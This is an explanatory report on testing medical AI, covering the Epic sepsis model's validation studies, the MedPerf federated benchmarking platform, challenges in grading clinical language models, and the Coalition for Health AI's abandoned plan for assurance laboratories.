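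Patient text is harder to share than any of the material in these five systems. Blood samples can be sent without names, and Sentinel's partners usually need to return only aggregate results. Clinical notes contain names, dates and unusual family histories, and a model's summary of the notes repeats some of these details. Sending the model to each hospital keeps the notes there, but the summaries must then be graded there too. The same product would score differently at two hospitals if one grader were stricter than the other.

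Proficiency testing could help most directly with that last problem, because the graders can take the test themselves. A central body could write a small set of fictional patient records and summaries and send them to every hospital in the network. Each hospital's graders, whether clinicians or AI models, would score the same summaries before they scored real ones. The central body could then correct for graders who were consistently harsh or lenient, and ask a hospital to retrain those whose scores followed no clear pattern. The fictional set would contain no private information, so hospitals could share it freely, but the central body would need to replace it regularly so that graders didn't learn the expected scores.

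## Early failures of medical AI and testing across hospitals, 2021 to 2023

Hospitals came to rely on predictive AI before there were shared tests for it. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. A reliable warning would be valuable because early treatment saves lives and doctors find sepsis hard to recognise as it develops. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although the FDA had not reviewed it and there was little independent evidence that it worked.

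### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the model on their own patients. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model had scored patients every 15 minutes. The researchers used clinical criteria to identify 2,552 cases of sepsis, or about 7% of stays, then checked whether the scores had been high before the patients met those criteria.

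An evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

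At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the flagged stays, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had often already started treating that patient. Only 183 of the 843 cases involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

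Epic disputed the findings. It objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed that the definitions differed and told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from a clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that a model built this way learns to predict the cases clinicians notice, at the time they notice them.

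In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the model's measured accuracy depends on which scores are counted. They calculated it three times for 77,582 stays at the same hospital, changing only the scores included.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
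| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the patient's score could rise, and an evaluation that counted the later score would credit the model with predicting sepsis. This could happen often, because tests or treatment for sepsis began before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases. Scores from early in a stay are also based on less information, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a vendor could truthfully report 0.87 for a model that gave doctors almost no useful warning.

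Results also varied between hospitals. In a later study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies of the model's first version.

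### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents, that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

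The new version performed better than the old one in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which compared them on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The old version's best result was slightly above the range Epic had originally reported, and its worst was close to what the Michigan researchers had found in 2021. A hospital could not have known from a single national figure which result to expect.

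The new version still needs local validation. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. The analysis excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that stage.

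Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. For almost six months the model scored patients without showing clinicians the results, so the scores could not influence treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. All three definitions are reasonable, so hospitals would have to agree on one before comparing results.

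Many hospitals were slow to switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. It is still unclear whether the new version saves lives, and the four-system study was not designed to measure this.

### How MedPerf tests a model inside hospitals

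In the four-system study of one product, the researchers had each site analyse its own patients by a common method and share only the results. MedPerf, a free platform from the non-profit engineering consortium MLCommons, provides software for doing the same with many models and hospitals. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

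MedPerf is a system for federated evaluation, so each hospital receives a model to test, much as Sentinel's partners receive a query, and only the scores come back. MedPerf delivers the software in containers, which are packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same way on different computers. A test goes through these steps:

1. A benchmark committee, which might include clinicians, patient groups or a regulator, chooses the clinical task, the patients to include, the labelling method and the measure of success. It supplies three containers: one prepares the data, one holds an example model and one calculates the scores. The committee registers the benchmark, and MedPerf's administrator must approve it.
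2. Each hospital runs the first container on its own records. The software converts them to a common format, checks them for errors and calculates summary statistics, which go to MedPerf's server only if the hospital agrees. The hospital's experts label the data with the correct answers, and the committee decides whether to accept the dataset.
3. Developers put their own models into containers of the same design. Each model has to pass a compatibility test and get the committee's approval.
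4. The hospital downloads a model, reviews it for safety and runs it on the prepared data. The scoring container compares the model's output with the hospital's labels and writes a results file. The hospital's computer does not need a network connection during the run.
5. Staff at the hospital inspect the results file and decide whether to release it. The platform combines the files that hospitals have released and shares the results under rules set by the committee.

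In a brain tumour test, for example, the scans, the experts' outlines of the tumours and the model's outlines would all stay at the hospital. The committee would receive figures for how closely the two sets of outlines matched. These figures contain far less information about patients than the scans do. They also contain less than hospitals would reveal by training a model together, because training requires them to exchange detailed updates to the model.

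The final approval protects patients, but it lets a hospital withhold an embarrassing result. A committee that wanted complete results would need participants to agree in advance to release them. The committee also cannot inspect the scans, so it has to trust each hospital's labels. If one hospital's experts drew larger outlines around tumours than another's, the same model could score worse there for no medical reason.

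Hospitals do much of the work. Karargyris and colleagues note that a hospital can spend heavily on preparing data and carry more of the risk than the developer, yet receive a much smaller share of any profit. MedPerf's standard terms of use reduce the legal work, since an ordinary data transfer agreement can take months to negotiate, but someone still has to extract and label the records. MLCommons quotes Alexandros Karargyris, who co-chairs its medical group, calling data preparation "a major bottleneck" that gets worse when the data are in many places.

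#### Pilot studies and later use

MedPerf's largest early trial was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a research competition to outline brain tumours on scans, in which it ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Two of the four smaller pilots, on brain tumours and on outlining the pancreas, used public datasets, with each dataset standing in for a hospital. A third used private videos to test whether models could recognise the stages of an operation, and the fourth ran the platform on cloud computers. Only FeTS and the surgical pilot therefore tested MedPerf's main promise, access to data that hospitals would not publish.

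Participants were mostly positive but reported thin documentation and unhelpful error messages. The committees also received so little information about each dataset that they had to check by hand whether it suited a given model. The trials showed that the software could run across many institutions, but did not examine whether hospitals would use the results to choose products.

MedPerf is still in use, mainly for research on brain tumours. MLCommons has added a browser interface for clinicians and others without technical training, and tested it in a study that ran a tumour-outlining model on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe. In August 2026 the platform also became available on Google's cloud in a version that hides the patient data from the developer and the model from the hospital. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports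 that one model in the tumour research was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. Testing at the first institution alone would have missed the model's much lower accuracy at the second.

*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compares MedPerf with other systems for sharing medical research and notes that MedPerf has no complete method for translating hospitals' different formats and medical codes into common terms. The committee has to write preparation software for each benchmark. This is manageable for brain scans, which come in fairly standard formats, but hospital notes vary much more in structure and abbreviations.

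### Why language models are harder to test this way

MedPerf needs a copy of the model that can run at the hospital. For a language model, this means its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. Companies that sell access to their best models over the internet rarely release the weights, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying. Even if a vendor agreed, hospitals may not have the hardware to run such a large model.

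Karargyris and colleagues suggest that the model container could hold a small program that sends each case to the vendor's online service and collects the reply. A hospital could do this legally if the service meets health privacy rules, but patient records would then leave the hospital, which federated evaluation was meant to prevent. The approach makes most sense for a hospital that already sends records to the same vendor for everyday work.

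Other testing services avoid the problem by using cases they are free to send out. *MedBench v4* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, can send randomly chosen questions to a developer's online model over an encrypted connection. Participants can also download a set of questions, run the model themselves and upload its answers. In both cases, the correct answers stay on the benchmark's server and the developer keeps its model's weights. But whoever operates the model receives the questions, so a hospital would have to remove everything that might identify someone before using real patient notes.

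A more recent solution puts the model and the test data together in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the company that owns the machine can't read them. Previously, according to Google DeepMind (2026), either testers gave the developer their test questions or the developer gave them the model's weights. In an enclave, neither side sees the other's material. The new cloud version of MedPerf works this way, and it checks that the computer is running only approved software before making any patient data available. A hospital still has to accept that its records will be processed on Google's computers, and a language model company has to accept the same for its weights, even though it may compete with Google.

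An enclave also does not help anyone understand a bad score. If a summariser averages 3.1 at one hospital and 4.2 at another, the committee will want to know whether the model missed diagnoses or the first hospital has messier records. Reading some summaries beside their source notes is the obvious way to find out, but both contain private details that are hard to remove completely from free text. An AI grader's written explanation may repeat those details. Each hospital would have to investigate its own failures and either describe them in general terms or write fictional cases that reproduce them.

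Grading is probably the obstacle that takes the most work to overcome. Once experts have outlined the tumours on a set of scans, software can score any number of models against those outlines with almost no extra work. But each language model writes a different summary of the same notes, so somebody has to grade every one. If all 41 models in the FeTS challenge had been summarisers, and each of the 32 sites had graded 20 summaries from each model, graders would have had to read 26,240 summaries. At the PDSQI-9 study's 11 minutes each, this would have taken about 4,800 hours.

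The scoring container could hold an AI grader instead, which would apply the same standard everywhere. But o3-mini, the grader that agreed most closely with physicians in the PDSQI-9 work, is also accessed over the internet, so the notes would again have to leave the hospital. A smaller grader with public weights could run on site, once the hospitals had checked its scores against those of their own clinicians.

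### ChatGPT and the medical licensing exam

Early tests of language models in medicine mostly avoided these difficulties by using exam questions. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's public release, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that ChatGPT had performed at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. It had received no special training for the exam. The pass mark is about 60%, and the study used 119, 102 and 122 questions for the three parts, according to *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*.

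Another early study, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, got more mixed results on the first two parts of the exam. On free practice questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners, ChatGPT scored 64.4% on the first part and 57.8% on the second. On questions from AMBOSS, a commercial study service, it scored 44% and 42%. Whether ChatGPT seemed to pass therefore depended heavily on who wrote the questions. The samples were also small. The 64.4% score came from 87 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so even that result could not show whether ChatGPT would pass.

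People still had an understandable reason to treat a pass as a sign that the technology was ready for medical work. As *Advancements in AI Medical Education* notes, doctors must pass this exam to show that they are competent to hold a US licence. The score could therefore be compared with a familiar standard for human doctors, unlike a figure such as an AUC of 0.63. Kung and colleagues cautiously suggested that language models might help with medical education and potentially clinical decisions.

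Doctors have to complete years of supervised work with patients as well as pass the exam. A doctor who can answer a written question about kidney failure has usually also learned to find the relevant blood results in a long record, and supervisors will have watched them do it. In early 2023, nobody had shown that a language model with the first ability also had the second, and later comparisons with real patient records suggested that models often did not.

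Exam questions were also popular with researchers for practical reasons. They came with an answer key, so no physician had to grade the replies. The patients in them were fictional, so researchers didn't need a hospital's permission, and they could type the questions into a public website without obtaining the model's weights. A small team could therefore test a new model within days of its release, while a study like the one at Michigan Medicine required access to tens of thousands of real hospital stays.

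## The plan for a national network of assurance laboratories, 2023 to 2025

Few hospitals can repeat a study like Michigan Medicine's every time they consider a product. In December 2023, nine researchers and officials proposed that specialised laboratories do this work for them. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024, first published online) argued that health care had plenty of guidance on evaluating AI but no public, nationwide way of applying it. An assurance laboratory would be an independent body that tests health AI products for developers or buyers against agreed standards.

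Several of the nine led the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations founded in 2021. Two were federal officials: Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, who coordinated national policy on health information technology. Their involvement made the plan more influential in Washington, but it later became one of critics' main objections to the plan.

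### What the laboratories would have tested

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* quotes the proposal's description of several levels of testing. The simplest was a technical check of accuracy and bias for one use. A laboratory could also report results separately for different groups of patients. At the deepest level, it would watch clinicians use the product and simulate what would happen at a hospital with a given set of rules and number of staff.

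That last kind of test could have revealed a problem that an AUC does not measure. Suppose a sepsis model flags 40 patients a day at a hospital whose response team can examine 15. The model's accuracy across all patients matters less than whether the 15 examined include the people whom earlier treatment would help. A simulation could estimate this before the hospital bought the model.

The laboratories would have served clinicians who wanted to check a tool from their electronic record vendor, another company or their own hospital. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance* reports that Shah and colleagues were especially concerned about unregulated products, including some for early disease detection and others for billing or scheduling. The hospital choosing between two summarisers would have been a likely customer.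 A public registry would have listed the results, and the laboratories would have kept monitoring products after hospitals installed them.

Shah and colleagues also suggested that laboratories could help developers fix weaknesses such as bias. This would be useful, but a laboratory that advised on a fix and then tested the revised product would be assessing its own advice. They listed alternative designs, including laboratories run by government or commercial firms, and recommended starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches.

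### Targets, draft rules and federal support

CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024 under Brian Anderson, a former family physician. That month Anderson said he expected about 30 laboratories to be set up within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared them with Underwriters Laboratories and with the car safety ratings in Consumer Reports, and promised public report cards. Each laboratory would hold data from its own part of the country, so a developer whose product was meant for mostly urban Black patients could choose a laboratory with records from such patients.

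In the same talk Anderson said that nobody had yet agreed on how to measure generative AI. This was a serious gap because CHAI was recruiting laboratories while its working groups were still deciding what the tests should be. The private laboratories that OSHA recognises, by contrast, test equipment against named standards.

By August, CHAI was promising two laboratories by the end of the year, although about 32 organisations had expressed interest in becoming one. In October, CHAI (2024) published draft rules for certifying them. The rules were based on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, and also drew on FDA guidance about the quality of real-world data. They would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and protect developers' data and intellectual property. ISO 17025 is a good basis for judging whether a laboratory is competent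 and impartial, but it does not cover what a clinical summary should contain.

At the same time, CHAI released a draft model card, which it likened to a nutrition label. A developer would fill in the product's intended uses, patient population, performance figures, known risks and biases, and maintenance needs. This would make information about two products easier to find, but not necessarily easier to compare, because their cards could still list scores of 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 from different tests. CHAI planned to finish both documents by the end of April 2025.

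In September 2024 Andrea Palm, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced that the Biden administration would launch such a network. Anderson said at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant.

Ten days before the administration left office, HHS (2025) published an AI plan that cited the JAMA proposal. HHS expected "a public/private approach to quality assurance" and raised the possibility of new regulations to support it. It would also explore using federal programmes to encourage hospitals and insurers to undergo audits by certified bodies with no conflict of interest. These were options for the next administration. If that administration had taken them up, the laboratories might have had customers under some pressure to use them.

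### Objections to the network and CHAI's replies

#### Control by large companies and hospitals

Start-ups and their investors objected as soon as CHAI announced the network. Reader (2024) reported in March that CHAI had left them out of the planning, while its members included Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Critics such as the venture capital firm a16z feared that established companies would control which new products could reach hospitals.

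CHAI replied that its large technology members would not be testing their smaller competitors. Anderson later pointed out that its roughly 3,000 members included start-ups and small health care providers. These replies addressed the fear that Google or Microsoft would evaluate a rival's product, but hospitals can be rivals too. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit Leading Health* named Duke, Mayo and Stanford as planned laboratory sites, and all three develop many algorithms. A start-up might have had to submit its product to an institution that was building a competing one. For this reason, Grogan and Lopez (2024), who run a group that campaigns on health AI policy, asked the Justice Department's antitrust division to examine the laboratories. Grogan had been domestic policy director in Donald Trump's first administration.

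#### Conflicts of interest

Anderson promised that a laboratory would have no commercial ties to the vendor whose model it was testing, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. The draft rules were weaker and required laboratories only to disclose conflicts. At a CHAI meeting in October 2024, one participant noted that some manufacturers test their products in their own laboratories and make very detailed disclosures. Disclosure can work where another laboratory can repeat the measurement. It would work less well for a clinical summary, because a reader who knew about a conflict still could not tell how much it had raised the score.

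CHAI had possible conflicts of interest of its own. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some start-ups shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*). The terms are not public. An organisation that certifies a company and takes a share of its revenue has a financial interest in that company's sales.

#### Intellectual property

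Companies and health systems both worried that a laboratory inside a competing institution would learn how their models worked. This objection had the best technical answer, because secure enclaves can hide a model from its host. CHAI's draft rules would also have required laboratories to protect intellectual property. But the host could still learn from the results. A hospital developing its own heart failure model, for example, would benefit from knowing which patients a competitor's model got wrong.

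#### Who would pay

About 80 people from CHAI's member organisations discussed payment at the October meeting. They broadly agreed that a developer should pay for a test before an FDA review, but not on who should pay for testing the many products that never go to the FDA. Some feared that a vendor that paid would expect approval in return, and would add the cost to its price anyway. If hospitals paid, the quality of a test would depend on the hospital's budget. One doctor proposed splitting the bill, with the developer's share rising over time.

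The variety of health AI products made it harder to fund the laboratories. One participant said the products differed as much as a microwave, a boat and an aeroplane. A laboratory needs expertise to test one type of imaging software well, but might not find enough customers for that type alone to stay in business. Meanwhile, CHAI's chief executive was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running within weeks.

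#### Access for poorer hospitals

A public registry would have let a small rural hospital read test results it could never have produced itself. This was one of the strongest arguments for the network, but it depended on the results being free and complete. In October 2024 it was still unclear whether CHAI would charge for access. Some participants suggested that about ten wealthy health systems could test products first and publish the results. Others pointed out that those systems' records might contain few patients like those in a rural clinic.

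Small hospitals also need help after they buy a product. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a different approach, the Health AI Partnership's network for providers with few resources. It helps four community health centres and one community hospital evaluate and install tools they choose themselves. The programme gives staff reusable skills but reaches far fewer places than a registry could.

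#### Delegation of public authority

On 18 June 2024 Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA asking what its role would be in the laboratories and how their work would differ from its own approval of devices. They warned against "outsourcing" the agency's role to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Michael Pencina, a co-founder of CHAI, told Fierce Healthcare that the statement was false. Tazbaz and Tripathi, non-voting members of CHAI's board, left it in July. Tripathi said he left because of his new post as the department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

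In a second letter late in the year, four Republican members of the House asked Tripathi what legal authority the office had to create laboratories, Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They particularly disliked that companies might pay fees to laboratories made up of their competitors.

CHAI answered that its work was voluntary, which was true because no law required anyone to use a CHAI laboratory. But HHS was considering incentives for audits by certified bodies while CHAI was writing rules for certifying laboratories. If HHS had tied its incentives to CHAI's certification, hospitals might have found it difficult to buy a product that CHAI's laboratories had not tested.

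US regulators already rely on private testing. CMS approves private proficiency testing programmes and OSHA recognises private laboratories, but in both cases a government agency decides who may do the testing and can withdraw its approval. Under CHAI's plan, a private group would have made that decision. HHS could have answered much of the objection by certifying the laboratories itself, though it would probably have needed new authority from Congress. *Misaligned by design*, a proposal for AI in Nordic primary care, adopts the American idea in roughly this form. It would assign regional testing to medicines agencies, notified bodies and research networks instead of creating a new organisation.

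### Central testing or recurring local validation

Some researchers doubted that a central laboratory, however well run, could tell a hospital what it needed to know. Two months before the JAMA proposal, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) criticised external validation, the usual way of testing a model before use, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. External validation means trying a model on patients from a different place or period from those used to develop it. Pencina and a co-author, Nigam Shah, also signed the JAMA proposal.

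Youssef and colleagues object that testing a model on one or two outside datasets cannot show that it is safe and reliable everywhere. Researchers often choose a dataset because it is available, and its patients may not resemble those of the next hospital to install the model. Many models use information about how a hospital works as well as about patients' bodies. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much between them.

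A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output. Two hospitals could receive equally accurate warnings, but only one might have a nurse free to act on them. An outside dataset contains no information about whether a hospital's staff can respond. Care also changes over time, so a good result from last year may no longer hold.

They therefore recommend testing a model at every site before it is used and periodically afterwards. A hospital would first test the model on its old records, then run it in silent mode, with the output hidden from clinicians, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's model. Staff would compare the output with patients' outcomes and use the data to adjust the model. After launch, they would keep checking it and retrain it when its performance fell. Software companies already manage many machine learning systems this way.

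Evidence from the Epic sepsis model supports much of this argument. The model's first version relied partly on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Michigan and Emory needed very different alert thresholds for the second version. A central laboratory could not have given both the right threshold without testing the model on patients from each site.

But local validation also has problems, the first being that a single hospital may have few cases. If a hospital tests a sepsis model on 50 cases and the model catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With the 2,552 cases in the Michigan study, it would be about 2 points. A small hospital might need years to collect enough cases to notice that a model had become worse, and longer to find out whether it failed more often for a minority of its patients.

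Many hospitals also lack the staff to validate AI tools themselves. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, agreed that a tool must be validated where it is used, but told a conference in 2024 that he did not know of any US health system capable of doing so. At Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, a data team tests each new product. One of Sanford's senior doctors told Axios that this takes a lot of work, still relies partly on outside studies and would hardly be sustainable for smaller systems. If local validation replaced central testing, the hospitals with the fewest staff would have to rely on vendors' claims.

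The proposal also fits predictive models better than clinical language models. A hospital that buys online access to a summariser usually cannot retrain it, so the adjustment that Youssef and colleagues rely on is mostly up to the vendor. A local test is still worth running, because the hospital can change the instructions or reject the product. Where hospitals can adjust a model, they end up with different versions, and a central test of the original applies less directly to each one.

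#### What a central test can add

A central laboratory could save hospitals duplicated work. Suppose 50 hospitals are each choosing from ten summarisers, and each has a physician score 200 summaries from every product, at 11 minutes per summary. Working separately, the hospitals would spend about 18,300 hours in total. If one laboratory scored all ten products and each hospital then tested only the best two, the total would be about 4,000 hours. This saving assumes that products that do badly at the laboratory would also do badly at most hospitals, which the laboratory would need to check against the hospitals' results.

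A laboratory that pools cases can also look for rare errors and compare groups of patients too small to study at one hospital. It can keep a held-back test set and use it to retest a model whenever the vendor changes it. Perhaps most importantly, it can make everyone use the same definitions. Mass General Brigham's results for one sepsis model changed with the definition of sepsis, so 50 separate local tests could easily produce results that can't be compared.

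CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes the laboratories as a complement to local validation, and Anderson had said in March 2024 that hospitals needed "a mix of both". Shah and Pencina could therefore sign both papers without flatly contradicting themselves, although the title of the earlier one calls for local validation to replace external validation. The practical disagreement was about where to spend limited money first, and whether a hospital could skip its own test if a model had passed at a central laboratory. The sepsis results are a strong reason to require the hospital's own test as well.

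### BeeKeeperAI and the heart failure data

In late May 2025, after 16 months of work on the network, CHAI announced that it had certified its first partnership for testing models. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, would run the tests on patient data from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. The first subject was chronic heart failure. Morehouse was especially interested in how patients' social and economic conditions affect the disease.

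According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms, marking pivot point for health*, the schools had already prepared a master set of records with identifying details removed. A developer using the service would specify which kinds of data its model needed, and the schools would select them from the master set. BeeKeeperAI's platform, EscrowAI, would then run the model on the data without revealing the data to the developer or the model to the schools.

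The developer would pay a price that depended on the data, the length of access and the complexity of the model. Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, gave no figures but said a simple test might take a week or two and would not be particularly expensive. Testing a model that combined scans, genetic data and clinical notes would cost more.

A test of this kind can show whether a heart failure model works on patients its developer has never seen, and equally well for different groups in the data. That would be a clear improvement on a vendor's own results. Two medical schools in New York and Atlanta cannot represent the whole country, although Fierce Healthcare described the data as nationally representative. Anderson acknowledged that the organisations then seeking certification did not cover the Mountain West, the Pacific Northwest or the Southwest.

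The service could not do local validation, so a hospital had to arrange a separate test to learn how a model would perform on its own patients. Running a model on stored records also could not show how doctors would respond to its output. A result for heart failure models would not help a hospital choose a summariser. Blum hoped to support dozens of other uses, including administrative ones, within three to six months.

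The vendor could also decide whether and when to publish its result, even though CHAI had earlier promised public report cards. This greatly reduced the service's value to hospitals, because a hospital that found no result for a product could not tell whether the product had done badly or had never been tested. NIST avoids this problem by requiring developers of face recognition software to agree to publication before it tests their products.

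Mount Sinai supplied the test data and, as an investor, owned part of BeeKeeperAI. CHAI's rules required disclosure of such links. The investment does not show that any result would be biased, and Mount Sinai stood to gain from selling more tests, not from favoring any particular heart failure model. But a testing company that depends on repeat business from developers has some reason to please them.

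When CHAI announced the partnership, no models were being tested and none were waiting to be. Blum said that many start-ups claim their model is finished when it is not, and that those already selling one might worry that another validation could cause trouble. The developers who were expected to pay risked losing sales if their models did badly, and had little to lose by not taking part.

### How CHAI gave up the laboratories

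By then CHAI had changed direction. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea of assurance laboratories collapsed in early 2025, near the start of Trump's second term, after conversations with hospitals. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country had described spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, and it could not afford to do the same for many more.

CHAI concluded that hospitals most needed help with AI governance, the work of deciding which tools to use and checking that they keep performing well. In June 2025 it named four more partners, all companies that sell products to help hospitals manage their AI tools: Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. Mara Lederman, a co-founder of Signal1, said hospitals that had managed a few pilot projects were discovering that their methods would not work for 100 or 300 tools.

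Anderson later called the laboratories a misstep, explaining that CHAI had assumed doctors and nurses would be most interested in testing products before purchase, but found that they cared more about monitoring after deployment. The explanation is plausible, but CHAI was slow to give it. On 3 June 2025 Anderson told members that the laboratories were "not dead", and described the change to Fierce Healthcare as a matter of naming. It is unclear whether CHAI ever told all 32 organisations that had expressed interest about the change.

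This history explains why some reports describe certified laboratories and others an abandoned plan. CHAI did certify companies, but used changing names for them.

| CHAI's term | Period | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance laboratory | Late 2023 to early 2025 | Independent testing of products; the planned network of about 30 never opened |
| Assurance resource provider | From mid-2025 | BeeKeeperAI's testing service, and companies selling governance tools |
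| Partner | From early 2026 | A broader group of technology and advisory firms |

In October 2025 Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that CHAI had certified two assurance laboratories, but did not name them. BeeKeeperAI's partnership was close enough to the original idea to be called an assurance laboratory. Signal1, which signed its certification agreement the same month, was not, because it helps hospitals manage their tools rather than independently testing vendors' products. The Mayo Clinic said in March 2024 that it already had its own laboratory, and UMass Chan Medical School and the research organisation MITRE launched another that month, before CHAI had drafted any certification rules.

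In February 2026 CHAI asked its partners to stop calling themselves certified. It said it was replacing the earlier scheme with a broader partner programme because members wanted a wider range of tools.

### The federal rejection of CHAI

CHAI at first seemed to be on good terms with the Trump administration. It met the transition team after the November 2024 election and several parts of HHS over the following months, and Anderson attended the White House launch of the administration's AI plan in July 2025. According to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025), Politico reported on 1 October that HHS did not support CHAI's efforts to have private organisations vet AI tools. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of HHS, said CHAI could become a cartel that start-ups felt obliged to join. Gizmodo also quoted him as saying that nobody should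 feel compelled to have their work analysed by competitors.

O'Neill and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, made the case in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI and its large technology backers the power to regulate start-ups, and objected that government appointees had sat on CHAI's board while HHS was planning outside audits of AI developers. They wrote that HHS would not let any private group act as a regulator with implied government backing, or make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories that the government could not hold accountable. *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised the op-ed on 8 October and warned of a "regulatory cartel".

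CHAI had no regulatory power, despite the claim that it did. It could not keep a product off the market, and the two officials who had sat on its board had no vote and had left more than a year earlier. The concern about accountability was more reasonable, because HHS had considered giving private audits a role in federal programmes. O'Neill and Makary did not propose another way for hospitals to get an independent comparison of products, though the FDA had just asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices.

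Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, left CHAI after the dispute became public, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, gave up his board seat. The timing suggests that they wanted to avoid a quarrel with the government. Anderson said that no health care providers had left and that several had joined, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system. CHAI also kept working with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals.

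### Political opposition and weak demand

CHAI had dropped the plan for laboratories months before the op-ed, so the op-ed cannot have ended it. The October attack led two large members to leave CHAI and made federal funding for any similar network very unlikely under the same leadership. It may also have encouraged CHAI to stop using the word "certified", which sounded like a regulator's term, but CHAI gave a different reason.

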